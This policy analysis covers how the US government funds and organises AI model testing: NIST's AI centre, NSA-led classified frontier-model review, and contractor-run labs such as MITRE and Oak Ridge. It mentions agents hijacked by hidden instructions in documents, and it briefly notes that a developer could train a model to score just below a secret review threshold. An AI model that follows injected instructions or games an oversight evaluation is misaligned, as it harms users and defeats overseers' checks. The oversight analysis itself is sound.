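For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $831.9 million for NIST, about $628 million less than before (NIST 2025). Congress provided $1.85 billion. The explanatory statement accompanying the spending law set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the centre (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*).

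The centre could therefore receive at most $10 million, although NIST's AI work as a whole had a guaranteed minimum. Later accounts often overlook the centre's limit. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members seek more money for 2027, describes the $10 million simply as allocated. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), does the same and puts the centre's funding at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

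The administration then changed course and asked to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The $11.0 million is slightly above the ceiling Congress had set for 2026. Under the same request, funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

Congress has not enacted that increase. The House markup provided $725.4 million for the laboratory programmes, close to the request, but this total does not show how much the centre would receive. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills for the year only on 12 November. Until Congress passes a full-year budget, the centre depends on the stopgap law.

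### Bills that would put the centre in law

The centre has no statute of its own, so a Commerce secretary could rename and redirect it without asking Congress. Several bills would establish it in law and authorise funding, but the centre would receive the money only if Congress then appropriated it.

The *American Leadership in AI Act*, the April 2026 U.S. House bill mentioned earlier, would authorise $10 million for one year and end the centre after six years. The centre could give agencies "input and support" on managing AI risks, but the bill would not oblige it to test any agency's system. Companies could choose whether to share data with the centre, and regulators could not use that data to regulate them. That protection should encourage developers to cooperate, but the centre would still miss anything they chose to withhold.

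In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved another bill, sponsored by Obernolte. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

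The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also covers the centre. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, so the centre's funding would depend on the outcome of a much larger political argument.

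Obernolte sponsored or co-sponsored bills or drafts with all three figures within three months. The invented costs from the previous section, $15 million a year plus $75,000 per system test, give a rough idea of how much the choice matters.

| Proposal for fiscal 2027 | Amount | System tests it could pay for in a year |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | $10 million | 0 |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million | 66 |
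| President's budget request | $28 million | 173 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 1,133 |

At those costs, testing each of the 445 high-impact uses once a year would take about $48 million. The centre would probably need more, because it also has to test models for national security risks and help write standards. None of the proposals explains how many tests its figure should buy.

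Staffing costs lead to a similar conclusion. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people for a year and leaves nothing for computing. NIST's earlier pilot needed 51 red-teamers to test seven simple applications, though they did not work full time for a year. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the agenda requires. It wants Commerce to sponsor an FFRDC to do this work.

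### Directors, reports and the White House

Two directors left the centre in 2026. The first, hired in April, lost the job within days, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director, according to ABC News. Other staff have also left. A shared laboratory can operate without a permanent director, but an agency that wants a multi-year testing agreement needs to know who can commit the centre to it.

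The centre also stopped publishing reports on how AI systems performed in its safety tests. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Public reports matter most to agencies outside TRAINS. When the centre published its hijacking results in March 2026, the benefits agency could have used them to choose a model without asking anyone for access. The centre may still share findings privately. It has good reason to withhold the details of a working attack, but it can publish a model's score without them, so security does not justify ending public reports altogether. The DualChem results became public in October because Scale released them.

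In November the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees could influence decisions on cybersecurity or biological weapons, and that the centre might soften or withhold findings that embarrass the AI industry. Nobody has produced evidence of an altered finding, but the administration does have a conflict of interest. It wants other countries to adopt American AI, and a report that an American model is easy to hijack could hurt sales. Commerce has the same conflict, so the centre was never fully insulated from it. Closer contact with the White House makes it harder for staff to resist pressure, and an informal arrangement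 leaves outsiders with fewer records to check.

The administration has also asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact agreed in September, but has not said how it will monitor them. The centre is an obvious candidate to do the monitoring. If it did so but published nothing, outsiders would have to take the White House's word that the companies were complying.

Defenders of the new arrangement reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about money is weak so far, because the administration had already requested the increase to $28 million by June, months before the reported change, and Congress still has to approve it. The argument about influence is stronger, because the White House, through OMB, can require agencies to test their AI, while NIST can only recommend it.

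The centre's influence would also depend on the Super Intelligence Force, a White House taskforce that President Trump announced in October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the announcement came a week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies. The taskforce will coordinate government's dealings with AI firms, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it. CISA belongs to TRAINS, so the centre could supply some of the missing expertise, but the taskforce could also take over the centre's role of bringing agencies together.

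The American Leadership in AI Act would give the centre some protection from interference. It would require the centre to follow scientific integrity policies under a 2007 law that aims to prevent the suppression or distortion of federal research, and it would let staff report violations confidentially. The centre's director would be the head of NIST or someone the head chooses. The Act sets no fixed term for the director and no deadline for publishing test results.

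## Classified model testing led by the National Security Agency

In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in testing AI models. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps defend classified networks, now decides which new models are so good at hacking that government should examine them before release. It already has much of what a shared laboratory needs, including specialists with security clearances and secure buildings. But it works mostly in secret, and an agency that processes benefit claims has few staff cleared to read secret reports.

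### How Executive Order 14409 divides the work

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. A model that reaches a certain threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model".

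| Task | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Design the benchmark and the framework | The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) |
| Advise on the design | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA |
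| Submit models | Developers, if they choose |

NIST, and with it the Commerce centre, therefore has no named role in the decision itself.

The order is loosely worded on that decision. It directs the three departments to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold, but it is usually read to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model has reached it.

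Developers can ask the government whether a model under development would qualify. If it would, the order asks them to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the order's wording, these partners get the model before the public does, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Press accounts often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release.

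The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but it leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that later in June the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the result a "soft compliance" system. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, she told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The reviews may also go further than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports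 that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

### What is public about the August framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has kept it private. The official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

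Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who heard about it at White House meetings on 4 August. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is closed (its developer does not release the weights for download), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to include the developer's own staff, who might otherwise use an unreleased model in their work.

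Officials asked companies to send models that are nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but leaves developers little time to retrain a model if testers find something alarming.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people, that the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. The government can still test an open-weight model after release, but by then attackers have it too.

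The White House has not named the participating companies or the trusted partners. It is unclear whether foreign governments could be partners, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft, while companies not invited to the August meetings had to guess at the rules. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026), and a coalition from the left and right was asking for its publication (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

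### The NSA's security centre and its call for "all the models"

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023, well before the order. The centre was meant to bring together the NSA's scattered work on AI security. It would develop evaluation methods and risk frameworks, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. It became the Super Intelligence Security Center after the government adopted the term "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

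The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the centre's subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This covers most of what could go wrong with the benefits agency's agent. Data poisoning would teach it the wrong thing, a hijacker would make it do the wrong thing, and data extraction would make it reveal the wrong thing. But the centre's mission is to secure AI in national security systems and in the companies that supply the military. A civilian agency could ask for help, since the centre also works with "other government partners", but helping it would be outside the centre's main mission.

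The order gives its tasks to the NSA's director and does not mention the centre. A presidential memorandum issued three days later directs the NSA, through the centre, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He said the NSA was talking to developers about the voluntary testing programme, but did not name them or confirm that any had provided an unreleased model. Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, writes that access might mean using a model on the company's computers, running it on the government's, or using it to test the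 security of classified networks.

Kosiba also wants the NSA to buy and use new AI faster, so the agency is a potential customer for the models it assesses. Its elite hacking unit could use a model with the abilities that the benchmark measures. Hacking experience should make the NSA a better tester, but it also gives the agency an interest in getting early access to the most dangerous models, whatever the review concludes.

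The security centre's place in the NSA is uncertain. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency is replacing its directorates with five new bodies, including one for cybersecurity and one for AI, and hopes to have them fully working by January. In September it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the security centre. The reorganisation aims to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, and testing will have to compete with that work for people and money. The order provides no new funding and sets no fee for a test. If the NSA pays from its own budget, agencies will not be charged per test, as they would not be under a direct appropriation to a laboratory, but none of that budget is reserved for testing.

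### Why one secure laboratory makes sense

A second laboratory for classified testing would mostly repeat the first one's work, as with other model testing. It would also duplicate unusually high fixed costs, because classified testing needs secure rooms and cleared specialists. Security clearances take so long that a new civilian laboratory would start well behind the NSA.

VandeHei overstates the case in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models, since the Commerce centre also does this. The claim is more plausible for testing codebreaking ability, which few people outside the NSA know how to judge.

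The NSA also has secret intelligence about attackers. Nakasone wanted the centre to use insights from foreign intelligence, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. If analysts knew that a foreign group kept failing to get past a particular defence in a power company's network, testers could rebuild that defence and see whether a new model gets through. A model that did would give the group a capability it currently lacks. A public benchmark would have to use flaws that are already known, which a model may have read about in training.

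Keeping unreleased models in one place also means fewer copies to guard. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of model details and threat data would attract attackers. One well-guarded site is probably safer than ten ordinary ones, but a thief who got in could steal from several developers at once.

Developers would gain from a single point of contact. If five agencies took turns with a model during the 30 days, each would have only six days to test it. The government has not yet provided a single contact. Axios' sources expected officials from several offices to share the review, and 高 reports that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and the Commerce secretary were jointly leading the work, with no single department in charge. Developers also have separate agreements with the Commerce centre.

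Recent work on encryption shows why developers need a place to take secret findings. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, and followed with specific guidelines for businesses.

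### Results that civilian agencies may be unable to use

If the NSA finds that the model behind the benefits agency's agent is exceptionally good at hacking, the official who manages the contract may not be cleared to read the finding. Even an official with clearance could not quote it in the contract or discuss it with the vendor's uncleared engineers. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention the civilian agencies that buy the models.

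The finding might also be of limited use to them. The benchmark measures what a model could do for a hacker, while the benefits agency mainly needs to know how easily a hacker could take control of its agent. A model's hacking skill might not predict whether it would obey instructions hidden in a doctor's letter. The two risks combine, because someone who hijacks an agent can do more damage if the underlying model is better at hacking. But the agency would still need a hijacking test, and then a test of its own system.

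CISA could pass some of the benefit on to civilian agencies, since it helps design the benchmark and can issue binding operational directives that they have to follow. It might order agencies to restrict what agents built on a certain model can do, without revealing how the NSA reached its conclusion. The encryption guidelines worked similarly, since a company can upgrade its encryption without seeing the mathematics. This works best when everyone should take the same step, but whether the benefits agency's agent needs to send email depends on how caseworkers use it, which the NSA's testers would not know.

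The order also calls for CISA to help agencies get access to covered frontier models for cyber defence, where appropriate. An agency could therefore receive a model without seeing the test results used to designate it as covered.

Classification also makes hand-over very difficult. Besides the usual testers and budget, an agency would need security clearances and secure rooms, and the NSA would have to agree to share its tasks. For most civilian agencies, a classified laboratory is therefore a permanent central service. These agencies could still take over unclassified work based on its findings, such as a set of attacks cleared by the NSA for wider use.

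### A method that outsiders cannot check

Even good benchmarks contain mistakes. The Commerce centre had to fix bugs in AgentDojo, although anyone could inspect it. A classified benchmark probably has bugs too, and far fewer people can find them. Its scores are also hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know the testing method. For example, a model succeeds more often when it is allowed more attempts, so changing the number of attempts could move it across a threshold.

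Some secrecy improves a test. NIST and Scale AI keep their questions private, but they describe the tasks and publish scores. The NSA could publish the kinds of skill it tests, the number of attempts it allows and how often repeat tests give the same result. It has a better reason to hide the threshold than to hide these details, since a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold during the review.

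Critics of the secrecy include people who want more regulation and people who want less. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, sees the arrangement as effectively a licensing regime, while Representative Lori Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Civilian oversight would not guarantee openness, however, since the Commerce centre has also stopped publishing reports on its safety tests.

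### Who should check the NSA's decisions

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. A director who set a faulty threshold would then apply it with no outside expert to catch the error.

The objection holds in practice, though it slightly overstates the director's formal power. Treasury and CISA share the design work, and the director has to consult other officials. But they all belong to the same administration, and Treasury is unlikely to correct the NSA on hacking.

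The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as independent assessors. Its candidates are centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, all with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation argues that because FFRDCs do not depend on developers for money, they have no stake in whether a model is designated.

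They do depend on federal support, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) notes. All four candidates already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still find a broken task or a scoring error, but might hesitate to tell an important customer that its whole approach was wrong. They would also have to keep their findings secret, so the public would learn little more than it does now.

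The federation accepts that assessors would add time and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the candidates already have secure facilities and technical staff. The added time depends on what the assessors check and when they start. Suppose the NSA needs 20 days to test a model and an assessor needs 15 to repeat the most important tests. If the assessor starts when the NSA finishes, the review takes 35 days, five more than the 30-day window allows. It would take 25 days if both started together and then spent five days comparing results. The assessor's staff could work at the NSA's site so that no other copy of the model has to be sent elsewhere.

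Even a short delay matters in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that expects a slow review can decline to take part. Rushing is also risky, since the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may already be too short to identify some risks. As a safeguard, an FFRDC could check the benchmark before any model arrives, which would add no time to individual reviews. Assessors could also concentrate on models that score close to the threshold. A second opinion is most valuable for a model just below it, because a mistake there could let a dangerous model reach the public without the 30-day review, while wrongly designating a harmless model would usually delay its developer by a few weeks.

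## Laboratories run by contractors for government

The Federation of American Scientists proposes drawing the NSA's outside assessors from the country's 41 federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). These centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, $31.3 billion of it federal money, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* from NCSES, the government's science statistics office. An FFRDC could also run a shared AI laboratory, but if the contract ended, the people who knew how to run the tests would not be government employees.

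### What an FFRDC may and may not do

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* reserves FFRDCs for special, long-term research needs that neither agency staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. A university, nonprofit or company can run one. The operator gets unusual access to government employees, facilities and sensitive data, including suppliers' confidential data. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency. MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2023) explains that the operator also cannot compete for federal work, except for the right to run an FFRDC. These limits should help with AI testing, because a developer has less to fear from lending an unreleased model to a tester that cannot use it to win business.

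An agency that wants to create a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) must first show that no existing source can do the job effectively. It must then publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action, notify the White House science office, set up cost controls and get the agency head's approval. It also needs enough in-house expertise to judge the centre's work. These requirements come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a rewrite that is not yet formally final. Nearly all agencies have already adopted the rewritten rules, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's client alert.

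The sponsor and the operator sign an agreement for up to five years, which they can renew after a review. The agreement sets the centre's mission, whether other agencies can pay it for work, and who owns the equipment if the agreement ends. The regulation calls for reasonable continuity of funding, but only as far as the sponsoring agency still needs the centre, and the agreement does not guarantee funding for the full five years.

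An FFRDC may work for an agency that does not sponsor it only if the private sector cannot supply the work, which could seriously limit a shared laboratory. The benefits agency's request for a routine prompt-injection test might fail that condition, because private firms also sell red-teaming. Agencies could avoid this restriction by sponsoring the laboratory jointly, with one as the primary sponsor. Joint sponsorship has to be settled in the sponsoring agreement, so it is much easier to arrange at the start.

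Federal pay scales and hiring rules do not apply to an FFRDC's staff because the operator employs them. The sponsor reimburses their salaries as part of the contract's costs and has to make sure those costs are reasonable. An FFRDC can therefore offer higher salaries than the civil service, but only if the sponsor agrees to pay for them.

### MITRE's laboratory for federal agencies

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several federally funded research and development centers, opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, in March 2024. MITRE decided to build the lab because agencies were asking its engineers for so many one-off AI assessments, according to Bloomberg (2024). The lab had capacity for 50 people on site and another 4,000 connecting remotely.

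It is unclear who pays for the laboratory's work. FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks* reports that Miles Thompson, who leads the laboratory, said MITRE would now provide assessments "as a service". That suggests customers pay for their own assessments, probably through MITRE's existing FFRDC contracts, but MITRE (2024) named no funder or budget when it announced the opening. It said private companies would soon be able to bring in their systems too. Their fees could help cover the fixed costs, but MITRE would then earn money from vendors whose products agencies might ask it to judge.

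The laboratory's early work consisted of five quick pilot studies, which MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) lists as a policy search tool, a system that recommends courses of action, a microscope, a hospital robot and a biometric system. A presentation by MITRE (2024) that August describes three completed cases:

- **Microscope.** A company had added AI to a microscope to help doctors diagnose cancer. MITRE wrote software that altered the images to imitate poor focus, bad lighting and lens distortion, and found that the AI then had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells. It advised the company to refine the product before using it in a clinic.
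- **Identity checks.** MITRE assessed systems that compare a face with an identity document. It listed potential risks, including unequal performance across demographic groups and failure to capture a usable image. It also found that forged data could deceive the document checks, and suggested looking documents up in an online database where security mattered most.
- **Hospital robot.** The robot finds a patient's room, confirms who the patient is and measures vital signs without touching them. MITRE identified 58 risks and ranked the danger of measuring the wrong patient and the danger of getting lost highest. It added further identity checks and better navigation software.

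All three cases were closer to system testing than to model testing. MITRE argues that assuring AI without a particular use in mind is hardly useful, or even feasible.

The three cases are weak evidence about security, because only the forged documents involved an attacker and none of the systems was an agent that could send email or search files. The presentation gives no error rates, so an agency buying an identity checker could not use it to compare products. In the same month, MITRE urged the next administration to publish red-teaming and testing reports on government AI and to require independent red-teaming, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). Publishing these reports would help agencies. MITRE sells independent testing, so it would also benefit from the requirement.

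In April 2026 MITRE's website still presented the laboratory as leading the organisation's work on AI assurance. But MITRE's *AI Assurance* does not give the number of staff, customers or completed tests, so there is no public evidence that the laboratory has ever worked at the scale it was built for. It appears to have ample computing power, since it can use MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, a cluster of 248 high-end Nvidia H100 chips.

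MITRE has continued related work, completing a pilot with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in March 2026 through the Health FFRDC, which it operates. *NIH AI Assurance Lab Pilot* (2026) found that researchers were building their own test tools because they lacked shared ones, and recommended a common laboratory to supply benchmarks and methods. The finding is plausible, but MITRE helped write the recommendation and runs this kind of laboratory itself.

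### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is a federally funded research and development center sponsored by the Department of Energy. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024) clause, the operating contract for each of the department's laboratories is also the sponsoring agreement. Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) has worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security since its launch, according to SoS-VO's *ORNL Launches Center for AI Security Research*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is also a partner.

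The Department of Energy probably pays for the buildings and the supercomputer, and partner agencies probably pay for their own projects. This is a guess based on how such laboratories usually work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the centre, doesn't give a budget or list the funders.

The centre has published more about its tools than about what it found with them. Lantern lets a researcher try attacks on a model interactively. Photon, which Oak Ridge introduced in March 2026, runs many attack scenarios at once on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Photon's developers adapted software originally used to train large neural networks to search for the settings that make an attack work, according to ExecutiveGov's *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*.

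Edmon Begoli, the centre's director, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that speed matters because a security assessment can take people months, while an agency may need to deploy within one month. Photon can shorten the repetitive part of the work, but it cannot interview caseworkers or decide which leaks would count as failures. It would also help less with a commercial model that Oak Ridge could reach only over the internet, because the provider's request limits would restrict the speed of testing, however fast Frontier was.

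Oak Ridge says its assessments cover hardware, software, data supply and human processes as well as the model, in fields from satellite imagery to nuclear monitoring. Its description of the centre does not identify any agency system that has passed or failed, or give the number of completed assessments. It also gives no targets for staff or volume against which to measure the centre. Some of these omissions are reasonable, given who the partners are, but they leave a civilian agency with little information for deciding whether to become a customer.

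Amir Sadovnik, the centre's research lead, said staff take lessons from one agency to the next, which is one of the better reasons to share a laboratory. At the same event, Begoli encouraged agencies to develop their own people because the field moves quickly and competition for staff is severe, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*.

### The proposal for a National AI Laboratory

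The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, within two years. It would study how to measure AI models, look for security risks, develop standards and advise on export controls. The Commerce centre would oversee it.

The federation describes a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full version. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Neither version would train leading models from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but testing existing models still costs millions of dollars a year in computing.

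Pay is the federation's main reason for using a contractor. It says new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay for most government workers, and senior researchers receive five times as much or more. If the maximum were $200,000, for example, a new PhD would receive $400,000 and a senior researcher at least $1 million.

An FFRDC would be allowed to pay such sums, but the proposed budgets would cover few of them. Twenty senior researchers at $1 million each would take $20 million of a $30 million prototype budget before the laboratory had bought any computing. The Software Engineering Institute's budget works out at about $186,000 per employee, including buildings and equipment, so its average salary must be lower. A National AI Laboratory on the same budget could outbid the civil service for some specialists but could not match AI companies' pay for all its staff.

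The federation seems to know this, because it also argues that people will accept less money for interesting work they can publish. It points to industry researchers who are seeking university posts at much lower salaries. Begoli similarly says that Oak Ridge keeps people by offering them work they often could not do elsewhere. This is a good argument for a laboratory that invents new attacks and test methods, but a weaker one for a laboratory that retests a benefits agent after every update, because that work is repetitive and the results may have to stay secret.

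Setting up the laboratory would take about 18 months. The Commerce Department announced its plan for a cybersecurity FFRDC on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later. On that timetable, a laboratory announced in January 2027 would have an operator in about June 2028 and would then have to hire staff, some of whom would need security clearances.

That earlier FFRDC is also a possible alternative. MITRE has run it for NIST since 2014, under a contract that now extends to 2029 (MITRE, 2024). The federation rejects it as a substitute because it deals with security and not with evaluating models in general, but an agency worried about hijacked AI agents needs security testing. Commerce could order a trial programme there without waiting for a new institution, provided the work fits the centre's mission. MITRE's and Oak Ridge's laboratories also make it harder for Commerce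 to show that no existing source can meet the need, which is the first legal condition for a new FFRDC.

Commerce must also have enough expertise to judge the new laboratory's work, and this condition could be just as hard to meet. The federation says the Commerce centre would supply that expertise, but the centre is short of staff, and some of them might leave for the new laboratory because it pays better. A contractor can do most of the testing, but government would still need a few specialists of its own to judge its quality.

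The new laboratory might also do little for the benefits agency. The proposal mentions helping to update procurement guidelines for federal agencies, but it focuses mainly on American exports, standards and the risks of advanced models. To serve the agency better, the proposal would need to add joint sponsorship or a reserved number of agency tests.

### Money, overheads and the temptation to grow

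Sponsors can cut an FFRDC's work much faster than its five-year agreement suggests. In April 2025 MITRE announced 442 job cuts in McLean after the Trump administration cancelled more than $28 million of its contracts, according to Virginia Business. Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) lists the cuts among the largest in a wave of layoffs at government contractors. The cancelled contracts were worth only about $63,000 per lost job, so MITRE was probably also responding to other losses or expecting more.

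Nothing links the cuts to the AI laboratory. The cancelled work that FFXnow lists includes an NIH contract on health equity and a Homeland Security programme on neurodiversity in the workforce. But cuts unrelated to AI can hurt a laboratory inside a large contractor, because the contractor has to pay for the same buildings and managers from fewer contracts. Under full-cost pricing, the remaining customers would pay more.

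Overheads also add to the cost of higher salaries. If a contractor pays a tester $300,000 and adds 60 percent for benefits, buildings and management, each tester costs $480,000, and $20 million a year pays for 41 testers. An agency paying $200,000 with the same additions could employ 62. The contractor is the better choice if its 41 testers are much more skilled, or if the agency could never fill its 62 posts, which is quite possible given how few AI specialists government has hired.

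The Congressional Research Service lists "mission creep" among the long-standing concerns about FFRDCs, along with agency oversight, competition with private firms and contracts awarded without competition. Operators have an incentive for mission creep because an FFRDC cannot bid for ordinary federal work, so the obvious way to grow is to persuade its sponsors that more of what they need falls within its mission. One of MITRE's cancelled contracts was with the tax service for "visioning support services", and it is hard to see, at least from the name, what special research need this met.

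The most worrying way for an AI laboratory to grow is from testing systems into building them. MITRE already does both. Its sandbox can train AI models for federal agencies, its laboratory has an environment for prototyping language-model tools, and in the hospital case it tested a robot that ran MITRE's own software. Developers should test their own work, but an agency that bought an AI system from MITRE would need someone else to test it independently.

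Competition could discipline an operator, but there is little of it. By 2029 MITRE will have run Commerce's cybersecurity centre for 15 years. Before renewing an agreement, a sponsor has to consider alternatives and judge whether the centre is efficient, but the federation acknowledges past concerns about how openly and thoroughly agencies do this. Long relationships attract good staff and let them learn the sponsor's business, but they also mean that after ten years the incumbent may be the only organisation that knows how the tests work.

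Tighter supervision also has drawbacks. When the Energy Department increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, it drew complaints of micromanagement. An expert panel convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses thought the best sponsors decide what research should achieve and let the laboratory decide how. For security tests, a sponsor could set the attacker's goals, specify the evidence it wants, and let the testers choose the attacks.

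### Contract terms that would help agencies take over

Under the purchasing rules, when a sponsor no longer needs an FFRDC, either another agency takes over the sponsorship or the centre is phased out. The rules do not require the operator to train anyone to do its work. An agency that wants to take over its own testing has to require that training in the contract, preferably before the operator becomes indispensable.

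Ownership of the test tools matters most, because without them the agency would have to start again. The sponsoring agreement must already settle who owns capital assets, but it may not be obvious that a collection of attacks is one. The contract should therefore name the attacks, the test software, the logs and the simulated claimants' files, and give every participating agency the right to use and change them. A permanent licence would be enough for tools the operator already owned. The operator should hand over the material after each test, so that the agency discovers a missing password or an undocumented step while the people who can explain it are still there.

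Agencies need more than written reports from a laboratory. The regulation requires research contractors to deliver technical reports, and it encourages agencies to share results with the rest of government where security allows. The benefits agency could learn from a report that a letter hijacked its agent, but it would need the letter and the test software to check whether a repair worked. MITRE's process produces a more useful document, an assurance plan that stays with the system after deployment and sets out what to monitor. The contract could require the operator to write this plan for the agency's own staff to carry out.

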